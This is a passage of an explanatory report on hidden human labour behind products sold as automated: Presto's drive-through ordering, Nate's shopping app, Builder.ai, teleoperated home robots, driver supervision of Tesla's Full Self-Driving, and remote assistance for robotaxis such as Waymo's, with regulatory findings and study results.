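The evidence about Presto Automation is much stronger. Presto sold Presto Voice, which takes spoken orders at drive-through restaurants, and told investors in five registration statements that the product eliminated "human order taking". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, found this claim false in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

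In the first version built on Presto's own technology, which restaurants began using in September 2022, software turned the customer's speech into text. The text appeared on the screen of a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India, who entered the order. Software then read a confirmation back to the customer. The system could not process any order unless a worker entered it. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing at a few restaurants in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70 percent of orders.

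Presto had nevertheless reported "non-intervention" rates above 95 percent, counting an intervention only when restaurant staff stepped in. If 100 customers ordered through the first version and restaurant staff helped with five orders, Presto's measure would give 95 percent, although workers abroad typed all 100. In August 2023, Presto was still claiming to take over 95 percent of orders "without any human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?*.

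In January 2023, one Presto executive objected that the company was advertising its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its account between October and December 2023, after learning that the SEC was investigating. It also disclosed that its non-intervention rate averaged 85 percent across the restaurants using its own technology. The 95 percent claim was therefore too high for many of those restaurants, even on Presto's narrow definition.

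Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC ordered it to stop violating the disclosure rules and imposed no fine, after considering the company's finances. A settled order is weaker evidence than a judgment after a trial, but Presto had published both figures for human involvement, 70 percent and 100 percent, in its own filings. Those figures don't cover Presto's largest customer, whose restaurants used another company's software, and the SEC gave no figure for those restaurants.

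### Nate's shopping app

Nate offered an app that promised to buy goods from any online store with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised over $42 million from investors. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that contract workers, mainly in the Philippines, placed nearly all the early orders by hand. Saniger has pleaded not guilty in a parallel criminal case, and the authorities' account remains unproven.

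In February 2020, an investor asked Saniger how often a person had to step in. Saniger allegedly answered that the automation succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time, and more than 99 percent of the time on the sites its target customers used most. The figures excluded problems such as declined cards and out-of-stock products, which made the answer sound careful. In June 2021, according to the SEC, an employee confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

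In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York likewise alleges that the automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors did the work. Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the rate and told some people the data was a trade secret. The SEC and the prosecutors worked on related cases, so their figures are not independent. But a court can examine the alleged internal messages and dashboard.

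The investor also tried the app, and the purchase went through. This proved very little about automation, because hidden workers can complete an order when the software fails. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a list of "VIP" investors whose later orders they were to complete promptly. The investor would have needed logs of who or what completed each order to learn anything about the automation.

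In the fall of 2021, Nate began using bots for a significant portion of orders. The bots could work only on websites engineers had trained them for, while Saniger had promised AI that could shop anywhere. Nate closed in January 2023. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and was free on a $250,000 bond, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). In the civil case, the SEC is seeking penalties, repayment of gains and an order barring Saniger from serving as a company officer or director, according to its announcement, *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025).

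### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London company that sold custom apps, is perhaps the most widely repeated example of hidden labour, but the evidence is weaker than for Presto or Nate. In 2019, when the company was called Engineer.ai, the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers in India and elsewhere did most of the work the company credited to AI. The company had advertised "human-assisted AI" and said customers could have more than 80 percent of an app built in about an hour.

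After Builder.ai entered insolvency in May 2025, social media posts claimed that its AI was really 700 engineers in India. Former employees told The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, that this was false. They said the company did employ many developers to write customers' apps, but that customers knew this and a separate team was building real AI tools. In any case, the number of engineers does not show what share of the code they wrote.

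The more serious allegations after the collapse were that the company had inflated its revenue. US prosecutors reportedly requested its financial records in 2025, though a request for records is not a charge. Revenue is also a separate issue from whether people or software wrote the code. The 2019 report supports the claim that the company exaggerated its automation, but the evidence that 700 people impersonated a chatbot is weak.

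### Robots with remote operators

Remote operation lets a company show a robot doing things its software can't yet do. At Tesla's event near Los Angeles in October 2024, Optimus humanoids walked among the guests, served drinks and chatted. Bloomberg reported that Tesla employees had controlled some of the robots' actions remotely. One robot told a guest a human was assisting it. According to an attendee, an engineer said AI controlled the walking.

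If both accounts are right, software handled the walking while people supplied much of the conversation and hand movement. Guests could not tell this by looking, and Tesla published no breakdown. Optimus was a prototype and not on sale, so nobody bought one that evening based on a false description. The event was still poor evidence of what Optimus could do without human help, especially for the millions who only saw clips.

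Remote "Experts" guide 1X's NEO through chores it has not learned, so the same question arises for paying customers. The company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that owners would approve each session, could put parts of the home off limits and could have the software blur people. These are useful privacy protections, but a buyer can't tell from them how many chores will need an Expert.

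*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported in July that operators would control NEO at first because it could not yet work fully autonomously. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) still described a robot that works under an operator in a virtual-reality headset. Neither article gives the share of tasks that operators handle, and 1X does not appear to have published a figure for its 2026 deliveries.

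In a July 2026 video, 1X showed NEO's new hands screwing in a light bulb and picking grapes. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026), citing an interview in Wired, reports that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely. The video is fair evidence that the hands can make these movements, but much weaker evidence that NEO can decide when and how to make them in a stranger's kitchen. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) similarly concludes that the hardware still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

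Other robot makers often don't say whether their robots are acting by themselves. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked whether ten videos from six makers, or the makers' pages, said so. Three did, all from Figure. One had partial labels, five didn't state it, and the site couldn't check the one from 1X because it had no captions. The sample is small, and an "autonomous" label is only the maker's claim. A missing label doesn't mean that a person was steering.

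### Is the human work a temporary stage?

Companies can reasonably defend hidden labour on the grounds that software needs examples to learn from, and people produce them by doing or correcting a task. In the cycle Kumar described at Amazon, staff label shopping sessions, then engineers run the software, find where it fails and label more sessions of that kind. 钟 describes a similar plan at 1X, which wants to get NEO into homes early, use remote operators for what the AI can't do, and collect data to make the robot more capable.

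If the defence is right, the human share of a given task should fall over time. Measuring that takes some care:

- The company has to count everyone. Presto's figures looked good because they left out the workers who typed the orders.
- Accuracy has to stay the same or improve. In the example of 1,000 orders, a company could cut the human share from 40 to 10 percent overnight by lowering the threshold, without the software learning anything.
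- The figures have to cover the same task in similar conditions. Suppose remote operators handle 80 of a robot's first 100 loads of laundry and, six months later, only 20 of 100. Meanwhile owners have begun asking for 100 cooked meals as well, and operators handle them all. The overall human share has fallen only from 80 to 60 percent, although the robot has learned a lot about laundry.

None of the companies discussed here appears to have published such a series. Kumar said that people review only a small portion of Amazon's transactions, but without figures from different years, outsiders cannot tell whether that portion is falling. It may well be, since Amazon had a strong financial reason to reduce human review and many labeled sessions to learn from.

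Presto came closest, though only after the SEC began investigating. People entered all orders in its first version and about 70 percent in the next. This is evidence of progress, but the newer version was running at only a few restaurants, which may have been easier than the rest. Presto later introduced a "Pure AI" version that, according to Verdict Foodservice, works without remote workers and passes orders it can't complete to restaurant staff. That would end the hidden labour but move some of the work to those staff. To show how much the software had improved, Presto would need to report how often the software hands over an order and how often it gets one wrong.

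The Nate case shows why a company's plan is not enough reason to accept this defence. Prosecutors acknowledge that Saniger acquired AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but they allege that it never became able to complete purchases consistently, even after years of manual orders. For NEO, 1X could publish monthly figures for operator minutes per load of laundry and for how often the robot fails or damages something. A steady fall in these figures would support the company's account, even if operators still did most of the work.

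## What must the driver still do in a car sold as self-driving?

The driver must watch the road for the whole trip and be ready to take over at any moment, sometimes with no warning. This is true of every Level 2 system, including Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Such a system steers, brakes and accelerates, and FSD also makes turns and parks, but the driver must catch any mistakes. The customer therefore does the human work in these cars, unlike at Presto, where workers the customers never saw typed their orders.

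### Taking over, second by second

A driver may have to take over because the car detects that it can't continue, or because it makes a mistake it doesn't detect. In the second case, nothing alerts the driver.

Suppose a car approaches a red light at 64 kilometers per hour and normally starts to brake gently 53 meters before the stop line. This time it doesn't. An emergency stop from that speed takes about 23 meters, so the driver has 30 meters, or 1.7 seconds, to notice that the car isn't slowing, decide that it won't, and hit the brake. A driver who gives the car another second to react uses up most of that time.

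Drivers can't rely on habit to know when to act. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's Model S owner's manual, warns drivers never to predict where the car will stop or continue at an intersection, since its behavior "may appear inconsistent". In 2025 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating reports of cars running red lights with Full Self-Driving engaged. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the agency initially identified six crashes, four of which caused injuries. The agency wants to know whether the drivers had a warning or enough time to respond.

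When the car does hand back control, the driver at least gets an alert. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, describe the sequence in the 2018 version of Super Cruise, a hands-free highway system from General Motors (GM):

1. A light bar on the steering wheel flashes red, and the seat vibrates or the car beeps. The driver must take over at once, with no advance notice.
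2. If the driver hasn't touched the steering after about 10 seconds, the alert repeats and a recorded voice asks the driver to take control. At 60 miles per hour, the car has traveled about 270 meters by then.
3. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car comes to a controlled stop, turns on its hazard lights and contacts emergency services.

When a Tesla needs the driver to take control, it sounds a chime and displays the message "Take over immediately". If the driver keeps ignoring warnings to pay attention and doesn't resume steering, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its flashers and slows to a stop. Stopping is useful if the driver has passed out, but it comes too late to help with a hazard a second or two ahead.

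In March 2025, an SU7 sedan made by the Chinese manufacturer Xiaomi crashed on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three people. According to Xiaomi, the car's Navigate on Autopilot feature was driving at 116 kilometers per hour, or about 32 meters per second, when it detected an obstacle near roadworks, warned the driver and began to slow down. The company said the driver then took over, and the car hit a concrete barrier seconds later.

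### What Tesla tells buyers, drivers and regulators

Tesla has described the driver's role in nearly opposite ways. *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) quotes a 2016 promotional video that included the line "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." The owner's manual now reads, "You are driving Model S at all times."

Tesla's recent advertising is more careful, but it still appeals to people who would like the car to drive for them. In July 2026 Tesla posted a video of Lois, a 93-year-old in San Diego who uses FSD to run errands and visit family. Osmonbekov contrasts the video with Tesla's own instructions, which require Lois to monitor the road throughout. In March, Tesla had reposted a video of an 87-year-old woman in a Cybertruck with the comment that FSD "can give you back your freedom". Chief executive Elon Musk has also written on X that the technology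 makes it safer for older people to get around.

Tesla tells buyers on its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page that the car can go "almost anywhere" under the driver's supervision, but that the features don't make it autonomous. Teslascope, a site that tracks Tesla software, reproduces 2026 release notes that include the warning "Do not become complacent." The same notes tell owners to start the feature by pressing a button labeled "Start Self-Driving". Once it is on, the touchscreen displays "Self-Driving" in blue.

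Tesla described FSD most plainly to regulators. In late 2020, a Tesla lawyer told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the city-street version of FSD was a Level 2 system and that the company expected the final release to stay at Level 2. Weeks later, Musk told investors he was highly confident the car would drive itself more reliably than a person that year. The department's notes of a call in March 2021 record Tesla's director of Autopilot software, CJ Moore, as saying Musk's public claims did not match engineering reality.

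The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because Musk was making a prediction and the lawyer was classifying a product. But buyers were paying in advance for a feature called Full Self-Driving, and they would have learned more about what they were getting from the lawyer's letter than from Musk's prediction.

Mercedes-Benz, like Tesla, has put the important qualification in small type. Its 2016 E-Class advertisement, which it later withdrew, showed a futuristic concept car with its front passengers facing backward. The Conversation reports that the fine print read "Vehicle cannot drive itself, but has automated driving features." An engineer at the American Automobile Association (AAA) also told Fortune in 2020 that Volvo's Pilot Assist and Daimler's Drive Pilot were potentially confusing names.

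### Names and rules in late 2026

In the United States, Tesla still calls its system Full Self-Driving (Supervised). "Supervised" replaced "Beta" in 2024, which InsideEVs interpreted as an attempt at clarity that kept the disputed part of the name. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla switched to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe in October 2026.

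Tesla has renamed its driving software in Europe, but drivers must still be ready to take over and are responsible for any errors, according to The Munich Eye's *Tesla renames driving software in Europe amid criticism*. Monitor's *Tesla preimenovala samostojno vožnjo FSD* reports that Germany's transport ministry had called the old name misleading. The Netherlands, Denmark and Slovenia have approved the system provisionally, and Tesla wants approval across the European Union, where a decision is due by the end of the year.

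Tesla has relaxed one of its supervision rules. In April 2025, one version of its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter required drivers to keep their hands on the steering wheel. By May 2026, the US chapter for newer Model S cars instead required drivers to stay attentive and ready. In those cars, a cabin camera checks where the driver is looking, and the driver has to apply slight pressure to the wheel only if the camera can't see their hands and arms. An August 2026 version of the chapter for older Model S cars still requires hands on the wheel.

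Tesla's system gives drivers who repeatedly look away increasingly urgent warnings. If they ignore these, it shuts off for the rest of the drive, and Tesla records what it calls a strikeout. After five strikeouts, Tesla suspends the driver's use of the system for a week. But it forgives a strikeout after three and a half days without another, so a driver who got one every four days would never be suspended.

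### The AutonoDrive experiment

Singer and Jenness tested whether the way a company presents a Level 2 system affects drivers who have all received accurate information about it. For this AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety study, they recruited 90 drivers in the Washington, D.C., area who had never used such a system. All of them drove the same 2018 Cadillac, which had Super Cruise and covered logos.

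The researchers told half the drivers that the system was called "DriveAssist" and stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. They told the other half that it was called "AutonoDrive" and stressed what it could do and how much work it would save. Within each half, participants learned about the system from a booklet, a video or a demonstration on the road. Neither description contained false information or left out anything important for safety.

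The DriveAssist and AutonoDrive materials differed in tone and emphasis. The DriveAssist booklet showed a driver with hands resting near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling driver with both hands behind their head. The AutonoDrive video showed the driver opening a water bottle with two hands, and its narrator read the system's limitations quickly in a flat voice.

Participants filled in a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles on a quiet Maryland highway with a researcher beside them, and then filled in another.

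**Beliefs.** Before the drive, 88 of the 90 participants knew that they had to pay attention at all times. They disagreed about what the car could do. The AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that the car would avoid a collision in all eight situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking toward the lane. It was also more confident in seven of 18 situations involving ordinary control of the car, and more willing to eat or hold a phone while using the system. After the drive, the groups still differed:

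| Belief after the drive | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the system doesn't respond to vehicles at its sides | 44% | 84% |
| Knew it doesn't respond to vehicles behind | 69% | 89% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it is | 42% | 11% |

The last row shows the share of drivers who noticed that the name was an exaggeration. Fortune reported it as the share who overestimated the system, which is nearly the opposite. As a group, AutonoDrive drivers still overestimated the system, so recognizing a misleading name may not be enough to protect drivers from being misled by it.

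The two groups' views of collision avoidance were closer after the drive because DriveAssist drivers became more confident, not because AutonoDrive drivers became more realistic. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight curve rose from 27 to 62 percent. They had spent half an hour on an easy road, which gave them a good impression of the system and few chances to see it fail. Singer and Jenness cite an earlier study in which 15 people made ten trips with adaptive cruise control and tended to forget limitations they never encountered.

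The researchers coded video from four two-minute stretches of the drive and timed how long people took to grasp the wheel when the system unexpectedly handed back control.

| Behavior | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with hands away from the wheel, first stretch | 81% | 61% | Yes |
| Time with hands away from the wheel, all stretches | 88% | 77% | Yes |
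| Time with feet away from the pedals, all stretches | 70% | 54% | Yes |
| Took more than 5 seconds to take the wheel | 23% | 6% | Not established |

Super Cruise permits hands-free driving, so the first three rows measure confidence rather than misuse. The last row bears most directly on safety, because a car at 60 miles per hour covers 134 meters in five seconds. But the researchers found no significant effect of the branding at their chosen cutoff of four seconds. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary, *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), reports that AutonoDrive drivers were more likely to take five seconds or longer but omits the four-second result.

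The handoff was also an imperfect test because the researcher in the passenger seat often told slow drivers to take the wheel, and some may have waited for that instruction. The study does not isolate the effect of the name either, because the pictures, wording and tone changed with it.

### Why watching is hard

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervising a machine can be harder than operating it. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, but the argument applies to driving as well:

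1. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable. They then leave people the parts that they couldn't work out how to automate, which are often the hardest.
2. People also have to monitor the machine. Even a motivated person can't keep watching for rare events for much longer than about half an hour.
3. Operators who no longer do the task by hand lose their skill at it. They also lose track of the current situation, which they used to follow by controlling it themselves.
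4. They have to step in when something has gone wrong, and this takes more skill than routine operation.

Making a car more reliable can make it harder to supervise. A driver whose car makes a serious mistake every day stays alert and gets practice at taking over, but if the car makes one a year, the driver has had months of evidence that watching is unnecessary. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which seldom need intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

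Unlike plant operators, car owners usually get no training in supervision, and they may have two seconds to respond where an operator has minutes. Some owners already use FSD for 95 percent of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, so they get little practice at driving. Robertson applies Bainbridge's argument to these cars, saying that a tireless machine encourages the driver to rely on it too much, even though pairing it with a person who is good in emergencies sounds ideal.

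Supervising the car may also be tiring. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) tested drivers before and after a period of everyday use, and a measure based on their responses to signals suggested that Level 2 automation increased their workload. If so, the promise to save drivers effort is doubtful even when the car performs well.

The problem is worse for the older drivers in Tesla's advertising. Osmonbekov cites a University of Iowa study in which drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals. The study's lead author suggested that declining vision or slower reactions might be the reason. Supervising FSD at a red light depends on both eyesight and reaction speed. A driver whose difficulty is a stiff neck or sore shoulders could benefit more, since the car does the physical work and the driver can still see and react.

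### Can the car make drivers pay attention?

Carmakers' main technical answer to inattention is driver monitoring. In 2020, Tesla's more basic system, Autopilot, required drivers to put occasional pressure on the steering wheel. It could detect a pull on the wheel but not whether anyone was looking at the road. Super Cruise already tracked the driver's head and eyes with a camera at the time, and Tesla now relies mainly on a camera too.

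A camera is a better check, but drivers still get around it. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes owners who post videos of themselves sleeping, gaming and watching television while the car drives. In November, *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reported dozens of dangerous cases in the United States and Canada. Tesla prohibits devices that defeat the monitoring and may permanently disable Full Self-Driving in cars where it finds them.

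These reports show that monitoring sometimes fails, but not how often, because nobody knows how many drivers the camera woke or warned in time. Drivers also fall asleep in ordinary cars. Tesla could publish strikeouts per million miles, which would at least show how often drivers ignore every warning.

Training is another possible remedy. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) held a workshop on a booklet, a video on the car's screen, a live demonstration and interactive lessons during a drive, and then held focus groups with owners. This work was about designing lessons and did not test whether they prevent mistakes. The 2020 experiment is a reason for caution, because participants who had seen a live demonstration found their training the most useful but were the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds.

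### Do misleading names cause crashes?

A driving system's name could cause a crash by leading a driver to overestimate the car, pay less attention and miss a hazard. Researchers have good evidence that names can lead drivers to overestimate the car. Singer and Jenness cite surveys in which people associated "Autopilot" with more automation than the names of other Level 2 systems, and considered it safer to do other things while using it. In their own experiment, the way a system was presented as a whole affected people's beliefs about it and some of their behavior.

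The best evidence on the later steps comes from a German simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), which Singer and Jenness also summarize. Participants who read material that encouraged trust looked away from the road more, were slower to take over in an emergency and were more likely to crash. But the simulated car had Level 3 automation, which allows drivers to look away until the car alerts them to take over, and the study tested different introductions to the system rather than different names for it.

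Investigators can sometimes establish from crash records whether a system was on, but not whether the driver would have been more attentive if the system had a different name. Comparing brands doesn't isolate the effect of the name either, because the cars also differ in their software, how they monitor drivers, where they are driven and who buys them.

Even the basic facts about a crash can be hard to get. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deadly US crashes in which a Tesla system was reportedly engaged, but the federal records are partly redacted, and an engaged system may not have caused the crash. In July, federal investigators confirmed that a driver had overridden FSD in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). An override alone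 doesn't establish the cause, since drivers may override a system by mistake or because it is doing something wrong.

Manufacturers reply that they tell drivers to pay attention, monitor whether they do, and make clear that the driver is responsible. Tesla adds that its cars have fewer collisions with FSD engaged. The AAA experiment partly supports the point about warnings, since almost every participant understood that they had to keep watching. But many still expected the car to avoid collisions it couldn't, and a driver who expects the car to brake may brake too late. Robertson argues that manufacturers who have worked to win drivers' trust should share responsibility when that trust is misplaced.

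Researchers can now study the effect of the name more directly in Europe, because Tesla changed it on a product already in use. They could compare how often the camera warned the same drivers before and after October 2026, ideally with a comparison group whose cars kept the old name on the screen. They would need Tesla's data and would have to separate the effect of the name from the effects of software updates and publicity about the change. Existing owners may also keep thinking of the system as Full Self-Driving, so a small effect among them wouldn't show that the name makes no difference to new buyers.

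## How much human help do driverless taxis receive?

Remote workers help driverless taxis, mostly by giving brief advice rather than by driving them. Waymo, the leading US service, had about 70 of these workers on duty at a time in February 2026, enough to help at most 2 to 5 percent of its cars at once. How often the cars request help is not public. A US senator asked seven self-driving companies for this figure the same month, and none provided it.

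The companies present these taxis as Level 4 systems, which drive in defined conditions without needing a human to take over. Passengers do not have to supervise the car, as owners using Tesla's FSD do. Company staff or contractors do any human work during the ride, and passengers seldom see them.

### What happens when a car requests help

Remote assistance is only advice, and the vehicle's own software keeps driving. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares its helpers to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's helpers, called agents, deal with one request and move on. Waymo's letter to the senator describes a session that goes roughly like this:

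1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a request. It may do so even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent who is certified for that kind of question.
3. The car's software stays in control and keeps working on the problem. Usually it finds an answer before the agent does.
4. If it doesn't, the agent replies, typically within seconds of the request. The reply may be a simple fact, such as whether the cabin is clean, or a suggested path around the obstacle.
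5. The car checks a suggested path against what its sensors show, and then follows it, delays it or rejects it. In one case that Waymo filmed, the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the path.
6. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

Motional's cars do more of the planning before a human helps. A car stops and sends a proposed plan, and the helper approves it or suggests another, such as making two lane changes to get around a crowded pickup area.

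Tesla also lets a person drive the car remotely as a last resort, when other ways of freeing it have failed. The car must be moving at no more than 2 miles per hour when the operator takes over, and its software then limits the speed to 10 miles per hour.

Communication delays matter much more when a person operates the car remotely than when they only advise it. If the video reaches the operator 0.3 seconds late, a car moving at 10 miles per hour is already 1.3 meters beyond where it appears on the screen, and the operator's command takes more time to travel back. A car that has only requested advice keeps steering and braking for itself while it waits.

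The line between remote assistance and remote driving is not always clear. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but it has built a tool that lets an agent prompt a car stopped in a lane of a fast road to creep onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Tesla's staff can "nudge" a car a short distance forward or backward without taking full control.

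### What seven companies told the Senate

On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often people helped the vehicles, how often that help changed the driving plan, where the helpers worked, what qualifications they had and how long signals took to reach them. He also asked about any crash or near miss that remote help had contributed to. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Markey's office, compares the companies' replies, including their answers to follow-up questions.

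| Company | Can helpers drive the vehicle? | Where helpers work | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 to the helper, 80 back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 from US centers, 250 from abroad |
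| Zoox | No | United States | At worst 333 |

All seven companies withheld the rate of requests for human help. Waymo called it a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It also argued that the raw number isn't material to judging the software, because the car resolves most requests by itself. May Mobility said that its rate was always changing and that companies don't count sessions in a standard way, so the figures could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and commercial secrecy. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies". Tesla skipped the question in its letter, going from 1(b) to 1(d), and said at the end that some answers would reveal trade secrets.

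May Mobility is right that companies' figures may not be comparable, since one company may count every request a car sends and another only those a person answers. A company can solve this by publishing both numbers and defining them. Waymo also told the senator that improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile, but nobody outside the company can check this without the rate.

Motional came closest to giving a figure. About 90 percent of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, but only about 6 percent did by 2026, which Motional credits to better lane changing and avoidance. The drop suggests progress on that problem, but it doesn't show whether the cars need less help overall, since the share can fall while the total number of interactions stays the same.

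Tesla and Waymo differ in staffing as well as in remote driving. Tesla uses only its own employees, all in the United States. About half of Waymo's agents work for outside vendors in the Philippines and hold Philippine rather than US driver's licenses. Waymo reserves the most complex work, such as responding to collisions and dealing with the police, for a specialist team based entirely in the United States.

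Markey's office objects to the overseas staff partly because of the longer delay. This objection is fairly weak when staff only give advice, because the car is still driving itself and an extra tenth of a second each way adds little to a reply that takes a person several seconds. The objection is stronger for remote driving. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and Tesla, the only company that allows remote driving, gave no figure for its own delay.

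A case investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board is the report's best evidence that remote advice can be dangerous. A Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote helper and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Every company had assured the senator that its vehicles would ignore unsafe advice. A car can check a suggested path for obstacles, but if it requests help because its software can't interpret a scene, it may have no independent way to check the answer.

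In March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate remote assistance and was preparing legislation.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo did not disclose how often its cars request help, but it published its staffing. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. According to Waymo, agents see a car only when it sends a request. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes them as "overseeing" the fleet, which suggests instead that each one watches 43 cars.

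The staffing sets a ceiling on how much help the cars can receive. If each agent gives one car undivided attention, 70 agents can help 70 cars at once:

$$\frac{70}{3{,}000} \approx 2.3\% \qquad\qquad \frac{70}{1{,}500} \approx 4.7\%$$

The first figure is the share of the whole fleet, and the second is the share of cars on the road, assuming half the fleet is in use. The true share must be lower because agents also wait for requests, and some spend time arranging tow trucks or talking to the police.

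Waymo's seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Its cars were giving over 400,000 rides and driving over four million miles a week, so there was at most about 1 minute 46 seconds of agent time per ride, or 10.6 seconds per mile. Driving a mile through a city takes much longer than that, so people can't be secretly driving these cars.

But the ceiling limits the agents' time, not the number of requests. They could answer about one request per mile if the average request took 10 seconds, or one every 11 miles if it took two minutes. The cars could also send many more requests than the agents answer, since the software resolves most of them first. The ratio is evidence that people spend little time on each car, which is compatible with frequent short requests. A commentary on the website Human Progress therefore goes too far when it concludes from the ratio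 that the system handles the vast majority of situations "without requesting human input".

The commentary compares Waymo with China, where regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles. That comparison also needs care, because such a rule sets how many people a company must employ, whether or not the cars need them. China has since loosened the rule.

The amount of human help a robotaxi service receives can seem very different depending on whether it is measured by frequency or by time. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. The next month, The New York Times reported that workers had intervened to help Cruise's cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that the cars were getting remote assistance 2 to 4 percent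 of the time. He added that the newspaper's figure counted sessions the cars had started, many of which the cars resolved before a person looked.

Both figures could be right. At an average of 12 miles per hour, a car covers 2.5 to 5 miles in 12.5 to 25 minutes, so sessions of 15 seconds to a minute would take up 2 to 4 percent of the time. Cruise's cars sound much more dependent on people when help is measured by distance than when it is measured as a share of time. The Times also reported 1.5 workers per vehicle, but that figure included operations staff other than remote helpers.

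Cruise's 2 to 4 percent is close to Waymo's ceiling of 2.3 to 4.7 percent, so Waymo's staffing figures alone don't establish that its cars needed less help in 2026 than Cruise's did in 2023. Waymo's cars probably did need less, since its agents can't all be busy all the time, but the evidence for that would have to come from how often the cars request help.

The ratio is also out of date. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported in October that Waymo had 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At one agent per 43 cars, the larger fleet would need about 465 agents on duty. If Waymo managed with 150 and cars didn't wait longer for answers, this would suggest that each car needed less help.

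### When many cars need help at once

An average of one agent to 43 cars works only if the cars run into trouble at different times. Suppose a single event causes 1,500 cars to send one request each, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Seventy agents would need almost 11 minutes to answer them all, and the cars would keep sending new requests in the meantime.

In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo explained afterward that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. This precaution normally takes a few seconds. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for replies added to the congestion and helped block streets.

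Adding more remote agents doesn't help if the cars can't connect to them. In August 2023, as many as ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach neighborhood, and the company blamed a music festival for overloading the wireless network.

Companies have some ways to limit backlogs of help requests. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its helpers are and can bring in more of them, move sessions to another center or take robotaxis out of service. Waymo automatically reassigns work if one center goes down. These measures work better for a busy Saturday night than for an event that stops hundreds of cars within minutes. Software that needs no confirmation at a dark traffic signal would help more, and Waymo said after the outage that it was updating its cars to handle such signals more decisively.

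### Tesla's robotaxis lose their monitors

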